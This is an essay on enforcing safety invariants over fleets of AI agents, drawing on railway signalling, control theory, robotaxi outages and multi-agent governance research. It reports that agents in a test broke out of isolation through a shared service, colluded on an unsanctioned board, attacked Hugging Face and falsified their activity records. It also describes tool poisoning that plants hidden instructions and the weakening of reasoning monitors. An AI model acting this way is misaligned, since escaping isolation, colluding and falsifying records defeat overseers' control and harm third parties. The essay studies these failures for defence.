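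Limits on information flow are harder still to enforce. Suppose an agent at a clinic knows each patient's test result and arranges follow-up appointments. It offers Tuesday to everyone who tested positive and Thursday to everyone else. Anyone who knows this pattern can tell a patient's result from the day. But if the controller looks at one patient's booking, it finds only a Tuesday appointment, which is an ordinary thing for the agent to send.

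The leak becomes visible only when we compare what happened with what would have happened if the result had been different. One way to state the rule is that, for any two runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ that the system can produce,

if public inputs(*r*₁) = public inputs(*r*₂), then public outputs(*r*₁) = public outputs(*r*₂),

whatever the secret inputs were. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) named rules of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of runs, so we can check each run by itself. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so we have to judge all the system's possible runs together.

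The operator can check for leaks by running the agent twice with different test results and comparing the appointment dates it chooses. A difference may be hard to interpret, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. A safer approach is for the controller to enforce a stricter rule that applies to single runs, such as barring any agent with access to test results from choosing appointment dates. The clinic then needs a second agent or a person to do the booking, and urgent cases no longer get earlier dates automatically.

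### Controllers that are safe but stuck

A controller that blocks every event it can is often safe. Wonham and colleagues call this a trivial solution, and because of it, the goal in the theory is to find the most permissive safe controller.

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with a simulated train, which an AI system drove through a shunting yard by recognising signals in camera images. The researchers tested two forms of protection, with 500 runs for each combination.

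| Protection | Distance travelled (arbitrary units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Map of signal positions | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Second program that checks each detection | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Both | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The AI on the unprotected train kept detecting stop signals that did not exist, so the train hardly moved and was perfectly safe. With the map, the system ignored any detection where the map showed no signal, and stopped the train if it failed to detect an expected one. The second program used conventional image processing to reject any detection it could not confirm. It rejected all the false detections but also many correct ones, including real stop signals, which the train then ran past.

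The researchers had verified the steering rules on the assumption that the AI recognised signals perfectly. Without that assumption, the train got into dangerous situations in 17% to 37% of the runs in which it made any real progress. The experimental set-up was simple, but the results show how much of the guarantee can depend on premise 4.

A fleet can also get stuck partway through its work, which engineers call deadlock. Two trains that meet head-on on a single track each need the section that the other occupies. The controller is right to refuse both, so neither can go forward. Purchasing agents can deadlock over money. Suppose two agents share $5,000, and each wants to make a $3,000 purchase that requires a $2,500 deposit. If the controller approves both deposits, the agents stay within budget but have nothing left to complete either purchase.

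Ramadge and Wonham call a system nonblocking if it can still finish its task from every state it can reach. To keep the purchasing agents nonblocking, the controller has to refuse the second deposit, even though it fits the budget. As with the overlap, the controller has to refuse one step earlier than the invariant alone would require.

The method for finding the most permissive controller can handle this, because it removes states from which the system can no longer finish as well as dangerous states. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) describes the procedure, which repeats both checks because each removal can expose new problems.

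Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The controller can close every door except one of the cat's doors. It must keep the two animals out of the same room and always leave them a way back to where they started. The most permissive controller lets either animal leave its room first. If the cat leaves, the controller locks the mouse in its room and lets the cat wander through the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the controller locks the cat in and lets the mouse enter only rooms it can return from.

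Rules that work separately can cause deadlock when combined. One rule might require a security review before an agent runs its tests, and another might require the tests before the review. Either rule alone lets the agent finish, but together they block both steps. Operators who add rules after each incident therefore need to recheck that the whole set still lets agents finish their work, as well as keeping them safe.

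Railways leave most of this to traffic management rather than the interlocking. An operator of AI agents could likewise leave it to a planner, whose mistakes might get the fleet stuck but could not break the invariant.

### What counts as a sensor for an AI agent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists the evidence as the system's actions, its outputs and whatever else is available. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in quality for a controller.

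A track circuit is a good sensor because the train's wheels operate it, so the driver does not have to report anything. The closest equivalents for software agents are records that an action creates outside the agent's control, such as a bank's ledger, a code repository's history or a gateway's log. These have faults too. A gateway's log may show that an agent requested a payment without showing whether the bank made it, and no log covers a channel the operator left out of the model. The controller can catch some of these faults by comparing records over time. If the log shows a request but the ledger shows neither a payment nor a rejection, the controller should treat the money as spent until it finds out what happened, as Zhu and Wang's system does.

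An agent's own report is a much weaker sensor. An agent that writes "I have cancelled the order" may have misread an error message, called the wrong tool or never made the call. It may also be lying, and a digital signature doesn't stop the signer from making a false claim. Self-reports also tend to fail when the controller most needs them, because an agent that has misunderstood what it did will probably report it wrongly.

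Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal what the agent intends to do, which no ledger contains. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor it may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

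False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a monitor reads the agents' reasoning and wrongly flags one action in a thousand. In a fleet that takes ten million actions a day, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a day, more than the Washington control centre received from its track circuits in a week. People would soon ignore them, and if the controller blocked every flagged action automatically, it would block thousands of legitimate actions a day.

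The controller can still use an agent's visible reasoning as grounds for refusing an action. If an agent writes that it plans to get around a spending limit, the controller can withhold permission and lose little if the alarm was false. Reassuring reasoning is poor grounds for granting permission, because an agent can produce it whether or not the action is safe.

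## Agents in open environments

Supervisory control theorems start from *L*, the set of all sequences of events that can physically happen. Engineers have to write *L* down. If they omit something, the controller can be safe in the model but unsafe in reality, and rechecking the proof won't reveal the omission. An environment is open if it can include actors, actions or events that are missing from the controller's model, and closed otherwise.

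### Where railways are open

A railway is an almost closed environment. Fences keep most people and animals off the track. A driver can speed up or slow down but cannot steer. The operator admits only approved vehicles with known lengths, weights and brakes, and its trained drivers and signallers follow a rule book. The environment assumptions in railway proofs are therefore usually true.

Railways can't exclude every outside event. Wet leaves or ice can make a train's wheels slide, which makes the braking calculation wrong. If a slippery rail halves the braking rate, a train that needed 960 metres to stop from 30 m/s needs 1,860, so a movement authority that ends a kilometre ahead is no longer safe.

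Level crossings let road users onto the railway, and the interlocking can't control them. At some crossings, the signals stay at danger until the barriers are down and the crossing is confirmed clear. At others, the barriers begin to fall only when a train is already too close to stop for a car on the track.

Rails also break. In January 2026 a high-speed train derailed near Adamuz, in southern Spain, and its rear carriages crossed onto the neighbouring track, where an oncoming train hit them. More than 40 people died. Spain's rail accident investigators soon suggested a broken rail as the likely cause. If they are right, the track failed and the interlocking had no conflict to prevent, because each train had its own track. Track circuits can detect a clean break because it interrupts the current, but they can miss a break that still lets current through.

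Railways handle these events with inspections, speed limits, barriers and extra stopping distance. They can do so because the events are familiar and new kinds rarely appear. A fleet of AI agents on the internet may encounter a new tool, a new kind of fraud or a new type of agent in any week.

### Three tiers of deployment

How open a fleet's environment is depends partly on whose agents the fleet deals with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by the rules that all the interacting agents share. The Australian government's industry department commissioned this framework from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, but has not adopted it as policy. The last column of the table below applies the tiers to a central controller.

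| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | Agents the controller can govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | A company's own coding and help-desk agents | All of them |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, by agreement | Buyers' and sellers' agents in one marketplace | Its own, and others as far as the agreement allows |
| Open environment | Nobody | A personal agent that books flights on the web | Its own only |

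On many railways, competing companies run trains on the same track, and all of them obey the same signals because whoever controls the track can shut them out. Agents from different companies could likewise obey one controller if it controlled access to something they all needed, such as a marketplace.

An operator can move to a more open tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a system built to serve human customers, which comes to include an agent the company does not govern if a customer sends an AI agent instead. Two companies' agents may also start out in a well-regulated marketplace, and one may then follow a link from the other to the open web. A proof that applied at launch can therefore stop applying even though nobody has changed the controller.

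### Harms that nobody has defined

Premise 1 requires the hazard to be a condition on state that the controller tracks. Signalling engineers begin with two hazards that everybody agrees on how to define, collision and derailment. An agent that deals with the public might mislead a customer, libel a competitor or give dangerous medical advice, and the list has no obvious end.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) distinguishes rules that a computer can always decide from those it cannot. A computer can always determine which tool an agent called and how many times the agent had called it before, but it cannot always determine what a message means to the person or agent who reads it. A controller could therefore enforce "No agent sends more than 20 messages an hour" as a global invariant, but it could not completely enforce "No agent misleads anyone".

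Some harms appear only in the combined behaviour of many agents. Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as energy or insurance, in which agents look for the best deal for their users. One seller cuts its price slightly and a huge number of agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, so the agents all leave for the next-cheapest seller, which then does the same. Every switch is authorised and looks like a good deal at the time.

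To forbid this cycle, someone would have to decide how much switching is too much. The framework suggests compulsory delays before a switch takes effect, and automatic pauses when too many agents do the same thing at once. A controller can enforce both, but they are proxies for a rule against the cycle itself. For example, a pause that begins when 10% of customers switch within an hour would also stop customers from leaving a seller that had just gone bankrupt.

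Bisconti and colleagues propose several ways to measure how a group of language models goes wrong, which they describe as preliminary and have not yet tested. One is contagion velocity, the time an error takes to reach half of the agents. To turn contagion velocity into a rule, the operator would need to choose a minimum time and recognise the error while it was spreading. A controller that could recognise the error then could simply block it.

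### Actions that never reach the controller

Premise 2, complete mediation, often depends on the assumption that agents can affect the world and each other only through approved channels. OpenAI made a false assumption of this kind before the July 2026 incident.

The company had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they were meant to be fully isolated from one another. But their work required a shared internal service that did not keep its users' activity separate. Some agents noticed traces of others, and about 1,200 ended up on the unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

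An engineer who inspected one sandbox at a time might have found nothing wrong, because every agent had permission to use the service. But isolation has to hold between every pair of agents. There are 719,400 pairs among 1,200 agents, and a single shared service can connect them all.

The connected agents could do more together than alone. METR found that some ran experiments that might ruin their own chances in the test but produced information for the others. Tests of isolated agents would not have revealed this behaviour, so the results of such tests did not carry over to the group.

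The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. This also undermines premise 4, since a controller that relies on such records would have false information about the fleet. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and because their data left out a small part of the activity.

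A formal model would have exposed the problem only if it had included the shared service, which would have made the proof of isolation fail. Without the service, the proof could have succeeded, but it would have described a system that OpenAI was not running, much as a SafeCap proof no longer describes a junction where an installer has swapped two wires.

Outside tools can also bypass the check. A controller can approve an agent's request to a product-comparison service, but it usually has no control over what the service then does with the data. The service may also change after the operator has approved it. Agents increasingly depend on tools that other agents wrote. Reid and colleagues cite research on servers that provide tools through MCP, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a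 year later.

In one of the framework's examples, an attacker updates a popular shared tool. The tool still returns the data that agents expect, but with hidden instructions to send information elsewhere. Some agents follow the instructions, and others pass them on in summaries to agents at other companies. Operators can reduce the risk by accepting only signed releases, although a signature shows who published the tool, not whether it is safe. They can also treat everything a tool returns as data, never as instructions.

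### Agents that owe the controller nothing

Premise 4 is that the controller can prevent any event it must prevent. Other organisations' agents don't ask it for permission, so their actions are uncontrollable events in the control-theory sense. Many are also unobservable. The controller can guarantee a rule only if the rule holds whatever those agents do.

Some useful rules pass this test. If a seller's agent lies to the purchasing agents about its products, the purchasing agents may buy something worthless, but they cannot spend more than their $5,000 budget as long as every payment needs the controller's approval. The budget limit depends only on payments by the operator's own agents. The rule "no hotel gives the same room to two guests" fails the test because it depends on the hotel's records and on every other customer's bookings, so a customer's controller can't enforce it.

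The controller also has less power to correct mistakes once another organisation is involved. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of several days of negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The company could cancel the order if the seller were another department, but here it has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The controller should therefore check the limit when the agent commits to a purchase, and a cooling-off period would give it a second chance to catch mistakes.

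The framework advises operators in open environments to treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker, even one that has behaved well, because an attacker can easily build a good record before attacking. It cites a study in which one persuasive hostile agent reduced the accuracy of a group's answers by 10 to 40 percentage points.

### A simulated town with a dishonest controller

Organisations that don't trust each other could agree to put all their agents under one controller, but some organisation has to run it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens if that organisation cheats. They designed CoordX, the system that performed best, so they have an interest in the result. To limit any bias, they registered each of their four studies in advance and published all 79 runs.

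Each run simulated two or three days in a town of ten agents. The agents had 39 tools for activities such as talking, working and voting, including four for crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. All the agents used the same Grok model. It was chosen as a hard case because, in another company's earlier simulation, a town of Grok agents had turned violent and lost its whole population within four days. One agent, Anchor, had an instruction in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict".

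In the first two studies, one honest controller handled every action. When it refused every use of the four crime tools, it blocked 124 attempts over eight runs, and no crimes took place because, by design, a refused action has no effect. In one of those runs, seven of the ten agents ran out of energy and died, which no rule about crime could have prevented.

The researchers also tried allowing a limited number of each crime. In one run, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and started punching instead. Recording every action with a digital signature made no meaningful difference unless something used the record to block or punish crimes.

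The third study tested punishment. Agents could report crimes, and the system penalised the offender if a report was proven. With witnesses as the evidence, 21 of 50 reports were proven and there were 154 crimes over five runs. With the signed record, 36 of 39 reports were proven and there were 118 crimes. But the penalties had little effect on the agents that received them, which typically committed their next crime an hour later in simulated time. Anchor, which had instructions to cause conflict, received 54 of the 57 penalties, so this is mainly evidence that punishment did not work on one such agent, whereas blocking the action did.

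In the last study, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and ran each of four arrangements five times. In some arrangements, one organisation hosted the controller and kept the only log. In others, each organisation checked every action itself. The cheating organisation let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and falsely accused the others' agents.

| Who checks the actions | Does one organisation cheat? | Crimes | False accusations upheld |
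|---|---|---|---|
| One host | No | 0 | None made |
| One host | Yes | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation | No | 0 | None made |
| Every organisation | Yes | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The dishonest host also rejected all 42 complaints against its own agents.

The researchers had scripted the cheating and expected these results from the design, so the table illustrates the mechanism more than it tests it. Only one organisation in three cheated, and the agents had no way to attack the system itself. The study also did not explore a weakness of shared checking. An action went ahead only if every other organisation accepted it, so one hostile organisation could presumably have halted the town by refusing everything.

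Agents from the honest organisations responded to the dishonest host with 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. They did not retaliate, and they never proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents. The researchers had expected them either to retaliate or to stop complaining when complaints achieved nothing. In this experiment, at least, the agents were no safeguard against a dishonest controller.

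Shared checking still needs every organisation to join and accept the same rules, so it belongs in the federated tier. It does not cover an agent on the open web whose owner has not joined.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Researchers disagree about how far mathematical guarantees can apply in open environments. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, makes the optimistic case. It proposes a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof can show that the probability of harm is below some limit, rather than that harm is impossible.

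Railway verification has the same three parts that Dalrymple and colleagues want to use for much more complicated systems: a world model, a specification and a verifier. Vu and colleagues modelled the track layout and their assumptions about trains, specified that there be no collisions or derailments, and used a model checker as the verifier.

*Safeguarded AI*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a £59 million programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, with the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that ARIA says people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

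ARIA has since cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research in the programme. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the phase's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and widened their scope to include multi-agent systems that people can audit. It later dropped a second round of projects on software that controls physical systems, and made cybersecurity the priority.

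Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its main reason for these changes, which were not a response to a failure in the mathematics. But without the second round of physical projects, the programme will produce less evidence about guarantees outside software, where the dispute is hardest to settle.

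The evidence within software is encouraging. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Like Sterling's theorem, a proof of this kind does not depend on predicting what an attacker will try.

Andrew Dickson made the case against relying on formal proofs in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof gives certainty about symbols, but somebody still has to show that the symbols match the physical world. Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model well enough, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough either. For example, proving that a new molecule will never harm anyone would require an accurate model of the human body and of how bodies differ.

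Dickson also doubted that AI would transform formal verification in time to help. That now looks too pessimistic, given Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries. But those proofs don't answer the main objection, because they rely on a model of a processor, and a processor is far easier to describe accurately than a body or a market.

The two sides may be closer than they seem. In a comment under *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025), the mathematician John Baez quotes Dalrymple describing the aim as guarantees "relative to specific contexts of use". Ammann also acknowledges that as proofs grow, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully. Dickson argues that in an open environment the guarantees depend almost entirely on these assumptions.

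The strength of Dickson's objection depends on the claim. It is weak against the claim that the fleet never spends more than $5,000, because guaranteeing that requires arithmetic, a reliable payment provider and no other way to pay. The objection is very strong against the claim that the fleet's purchases never harm anyone, which would require a model of everyone they affect.

### Contracts that hold with a probability

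Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make a more technical objection about shielding, in which a component corrects or blocks an AI system's actions before they can lead to harm. To build a shield, engineers need a model of how the environment responds to actions, as they do for a supervisor in control theory. They assert that the environments of language-model agents violate this requirement, but they give no detailed argument. The claim is plausible for an agent that roams the web, but it is too broad, because a spending controller needs only the maximum cost of each payment.

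It proposes a chain of assume-guarantee contracts instead. Under such a contract, a component guarantees a stated result if a stated assumption is true. Railways already depend on contracts like this. The interlocking assumes that each train stays within its authority, and the onboard equipment guarantees this, assuming the brakes work as expected.

Bensalem and colleagues attach a probability to each guarantee and use three layers. In their example, a carer asks a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

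1. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules of the home, before considering the state of the building.
2. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the present conditions. It blocks the visit to room 15 because of a clinical procedure there.
3. The third controls the robot as it moves, and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer relies on the guarantee of the layer before it. The paper argues that one check cannot replace all three because the information they need arrives at different times. For example, nobody can tell from the plan whether a resident will step into the corridor an hour later.

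The probability that the whole system is safe is

*P*(safe) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃,

where *p*₁ is the probability that the first layer keeps its guarantee, *p*₂ the probability that the second does so given that the first has, and *p*₃ the probability that the third does so given that both others have. If each is 99%, the system is safe about 97% of the time. A robot that makes 20 rounds a day would then have an unsafe round about every two days.

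If we know only each layer's overall success rate, we can add the failure rates to get a lower limit on safety. Three layers that each fail 1% of the time give at least 97% safety, however their failures are related. The paper also gives a tighter limit, which adds back the chance of each pair of layers failing together, but this limit can be too high. If all three layers fail on the same 1% of rounds, it gives 100% safety when the true figure is 99%.

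The probabilities are hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones, so statistical methods that assume independent samples do not apply. If several layers use the same language model, one flaw may affect them all. The operator also has to estimate the probabilities again whenever it changes the model.

The framework also covers only one agent. In a fleet, one agent's messages can mislead another without an openly malicious instruction, and the first layer checks only whether a human authorised the request. Bensalem and colleagues call extending it to many agents the most important unfinished work in the field.

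Even a complete version would not establish a global invariant, because a high probability of safety still allows some violations. Probabilistic contracts are better suited to harms a controller cannot rule out, such as a robot bumping into someone, than to a spending limit it can enforce exactly.

A contract also needs someone to take responsibility for keeping it. A payment provider can promise that a payment it reports as failed will never go through later, and pay compensation if it does. On the open web, there may be nobody to make such a promise.

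### Narrowing the environment

The operator can make an open environment less open instead of modelling it. Railways did this with fences and rails, and accepted that trains would go only where there was track.

For open environments, Reid and colleagues suggest giving agents narrow goals, standard procedures and no tools that could do serious damage. These limits suit an agent that answers common customer questions or turns insurance documents into structured records, but they leave an agent much less freedom to solve unusual problems.

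Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite measurements of that cost for CaMeL, a security system for AI agents. CaMeL fixes the agent's actions from the user's trusted request, so that text from a website or an email cannot change them. Agents with CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard test, or 67% under a stricter policy, while undefended agents solved 84%. In the simulated town, the strict rule removed only 4 of the 39 tools, and those four existed only for committing crimes. Real tools are rarely so easy to sort. For example, blocking an agent from sending email prevents it from leaking data that way, but also from replying to customers' emails.

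A sandbox, by contrast, lets the agent do nearly anything inside it, while the operator controls what crosses the boundary. But useful work usually requires something from outside, such as software packages or current data. The July incident showed that anything several sandboxes share is part of their boundary. Giving each agent its own copy of the shared service would have closed that channel, but it would have meant running thousands of copies.

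The operator can also limit where and when agents may act. A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive. Bensalem and colleagues extend the idea to language-model agents by adding conditions such as who has authorised the work and which privacy rules apply. If conditions get worse, the controller can restrict the agent instead of stopping it. In their example, a robot may still use a badly lit corridor, but only below a set speed.

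These limits help only if the controller can tell when the agents have left the permitted conditions. Conditions may change without the agents doing anything new, as when a blackout switches off the traffic lights around a robotaxi. For software agents, the change may be harder to detect. A customer-service agent might receive the same kind of message from a person one day and from another company's agent the next.

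Many companies already accept the limitations of narrow agents. When Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in mid-2026, they found that most agents that dealt with outsiders had tightly limited jobs, and that it was still unclear where highly autonomous ones would be worth the risk. Consumers don't need a risk department's approval, and some already use general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, which can check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems. A company that restricts its own agents therefore still has to expect requests from agents without such restrictions.

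## Safe states and the cost of stopping

Premise 5 is that the fleet has a safe state, a condition it can enter and remain in without causing harm. The fleet must be able to reach this state in time from wherever it is, and events outside the controller's power must not make the state dangerous once the fleet is there. Many safe states have a time limit. For example, a lift stuck between floors is safe for an hour but not for a week.

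Engineers describe systems by what they do after a fault:

- A fail-safe system stops. Most railway signalling works this way.
- A fail-operational system continues, because stopping would itself be dangerous. An airliner that loses an engine has to keep flying, so it needs another engine that can keep it in the air.
- A system in degraded operation continues under stricter limits. If a signal fails at danger, a signaller can authorise a driver to pass it slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction. Bensalem and colleagues' robot, which may use a badly lit corridor only below a set speed, is another example.

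Fail-safe designs are usually the cheapest, since the system only has to detect the fault and stop. A fail-operational system needs spare equipment that can take over from the failed part.

### Why stopping suits trains

A stopped train is safe mainly because the interlocking has already reserved the track it stands on, so no other train has permission to cross its path. Its wheels keep the track circuit occupied, which holds the signal behind it at danger. A train that stops without warning is therefore protected even if nobody knows why it stopped. This protection depends on detection, as the accident near Fort Totten showed when train 112 hit train 214, which was standing still.

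Even on railways, stopping is not always safe. A train halted in a tunnel may have no lighting or ventilation, and impatient passengers may climb down beside a live rail. Stopping is much more dangerous when the train is on fire. When a freight shuttle caught fire in the Channel Tunnel in November 1996, the driver tried to take it out at the far end, as the rules then required. A warning light then indicated a possible derailment risk, for which the right response was to stop, so the driver stopped, and smoke surrounded the train. Everyone on board escaped through the service tunnel, but neither stopping nor continuing was safe against both fire and derailment.

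Roads offer a stopped car much less protection. No lane is reserved for it and no signal holds back the traffic behind it, so it relies on other drivers to notice it. The industry calls a driverless car's safe state the "minimal risk condition", a term from a standard that also defines levels of automation. A level 4 car must reach this condition by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the term needs a minimum standard. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs in level 3 if, while waiting for remote help, it pauses in a busy lane in a way a human driver would not.

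### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

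Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to its California regulator. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service in most areas the next day.

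Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

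According to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing in March 2026, at least three stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders.

Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. During an earthquake, the remote staff might be unreachable as well as overloaded. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks.

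### Why the requests arrived together

A staff that copes easily on most days can fall far behind on others. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and 20 assistants, and each request takes a minute to answer. On an ordinary day, each car drives for an average of an hour between requests, so about 13 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants can answer 20.

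On such a day the requests are independent (one car meets a double-parked lorry, another a burst pipe), so they spread out over the hour, and more than nine in ten get an assistant immediately. A blackout makes every car send more requests at the same time. The assistants can answer only 20 requests a minute, so once they are all busy, each of the 800 cars gets one answer every 800/20 = 40 minutes. If a car can drive for only 15 minutes before it needs another answer, it stands still for the other 25.

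In general, with *N* cars, *m* answers a minute and *D* minutes of driving between requests, the wait in an overloaded system settles at

*W* = *N*/*m* − *D* minutes,

which includes the minute it takes to answer.

| Driving time between requests | Time until the car gets its answer | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | About 1 minute | About 13 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 |
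| 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 500 |
| 6 minutes | 34 minutes | 680 |

When the cars need help twice as often, the number of stopped cars rises about fifteenfold. The assistants' average workload on ordinary days doesn't indicate this risk, because they were idle a third of the time.

The operator could hire more assistants, but it would need at least 50 to keep up in the third row and about 115 in the last, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff who normally do other work would cost less than a permanent reserve.

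Taking 400 of the 800 cars off the road early also cuts the wait in the third row from 25 minutes to 5, and the number of stopped cars from 500 to 100. This supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have acted sooner. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

The third remedy is to give the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and the cars then depend more on their own software to judge when it is safe to cross.

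The order in which assistants answer requests matters too. Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car stuck behind another can't move even after an assistant clears it to go. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. To end a jam, someone has to consider the cars together and decide which must move first.

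### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some passengers spent nearly two hours in the cars.

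*用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (FintecDaily, 2026) includes one passenger's account. The car jerked as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a message to stay inside with the seat belt on and wait about five minutes for help. Ten minutes later nobody had come. The passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an employee who blamed a network fault, and got out.

Police said nobody was injured, but iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports several collisions in which following vehicles failed to stop in time. On a railway, engineers might have classed the stop as a right-side failure, because signals would have held back the following trains.

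The police preliminarily blamed a "system failure". iFeng reports, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as a precaution. Industry analysts cited by TechNode (2026) also suspected a "safe stop", triggered by either a communication problem or a software flaw. In April a city transport official promised to publish the investigation's findings. FintecDaily reports that the company had still not disclosed the cause by early September, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars stopped by design.

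The authorities responded to the stoppage well beyond Wuhan:

- Apollo Go suspended its service throughout the city on 1 April.
- Later that month, China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving. Fortune (2026) reports that companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities.
- Regulators finished a safety review of the whole industry in late June, and some cities then began to issue permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).
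- In August, passengers in some outlying districts of Wuhan could book cars again. In late November, Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

China also introduced its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 cars in August, as *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. iFeng describes a late draft under which a car must rely on its own systems, not remote staff, if the connection becomes unstable or remote assistance fails. Such a rule would address both the San Francisco backlog and a lost connection, whether or not a lost connection caused the trouble in Wuhan.

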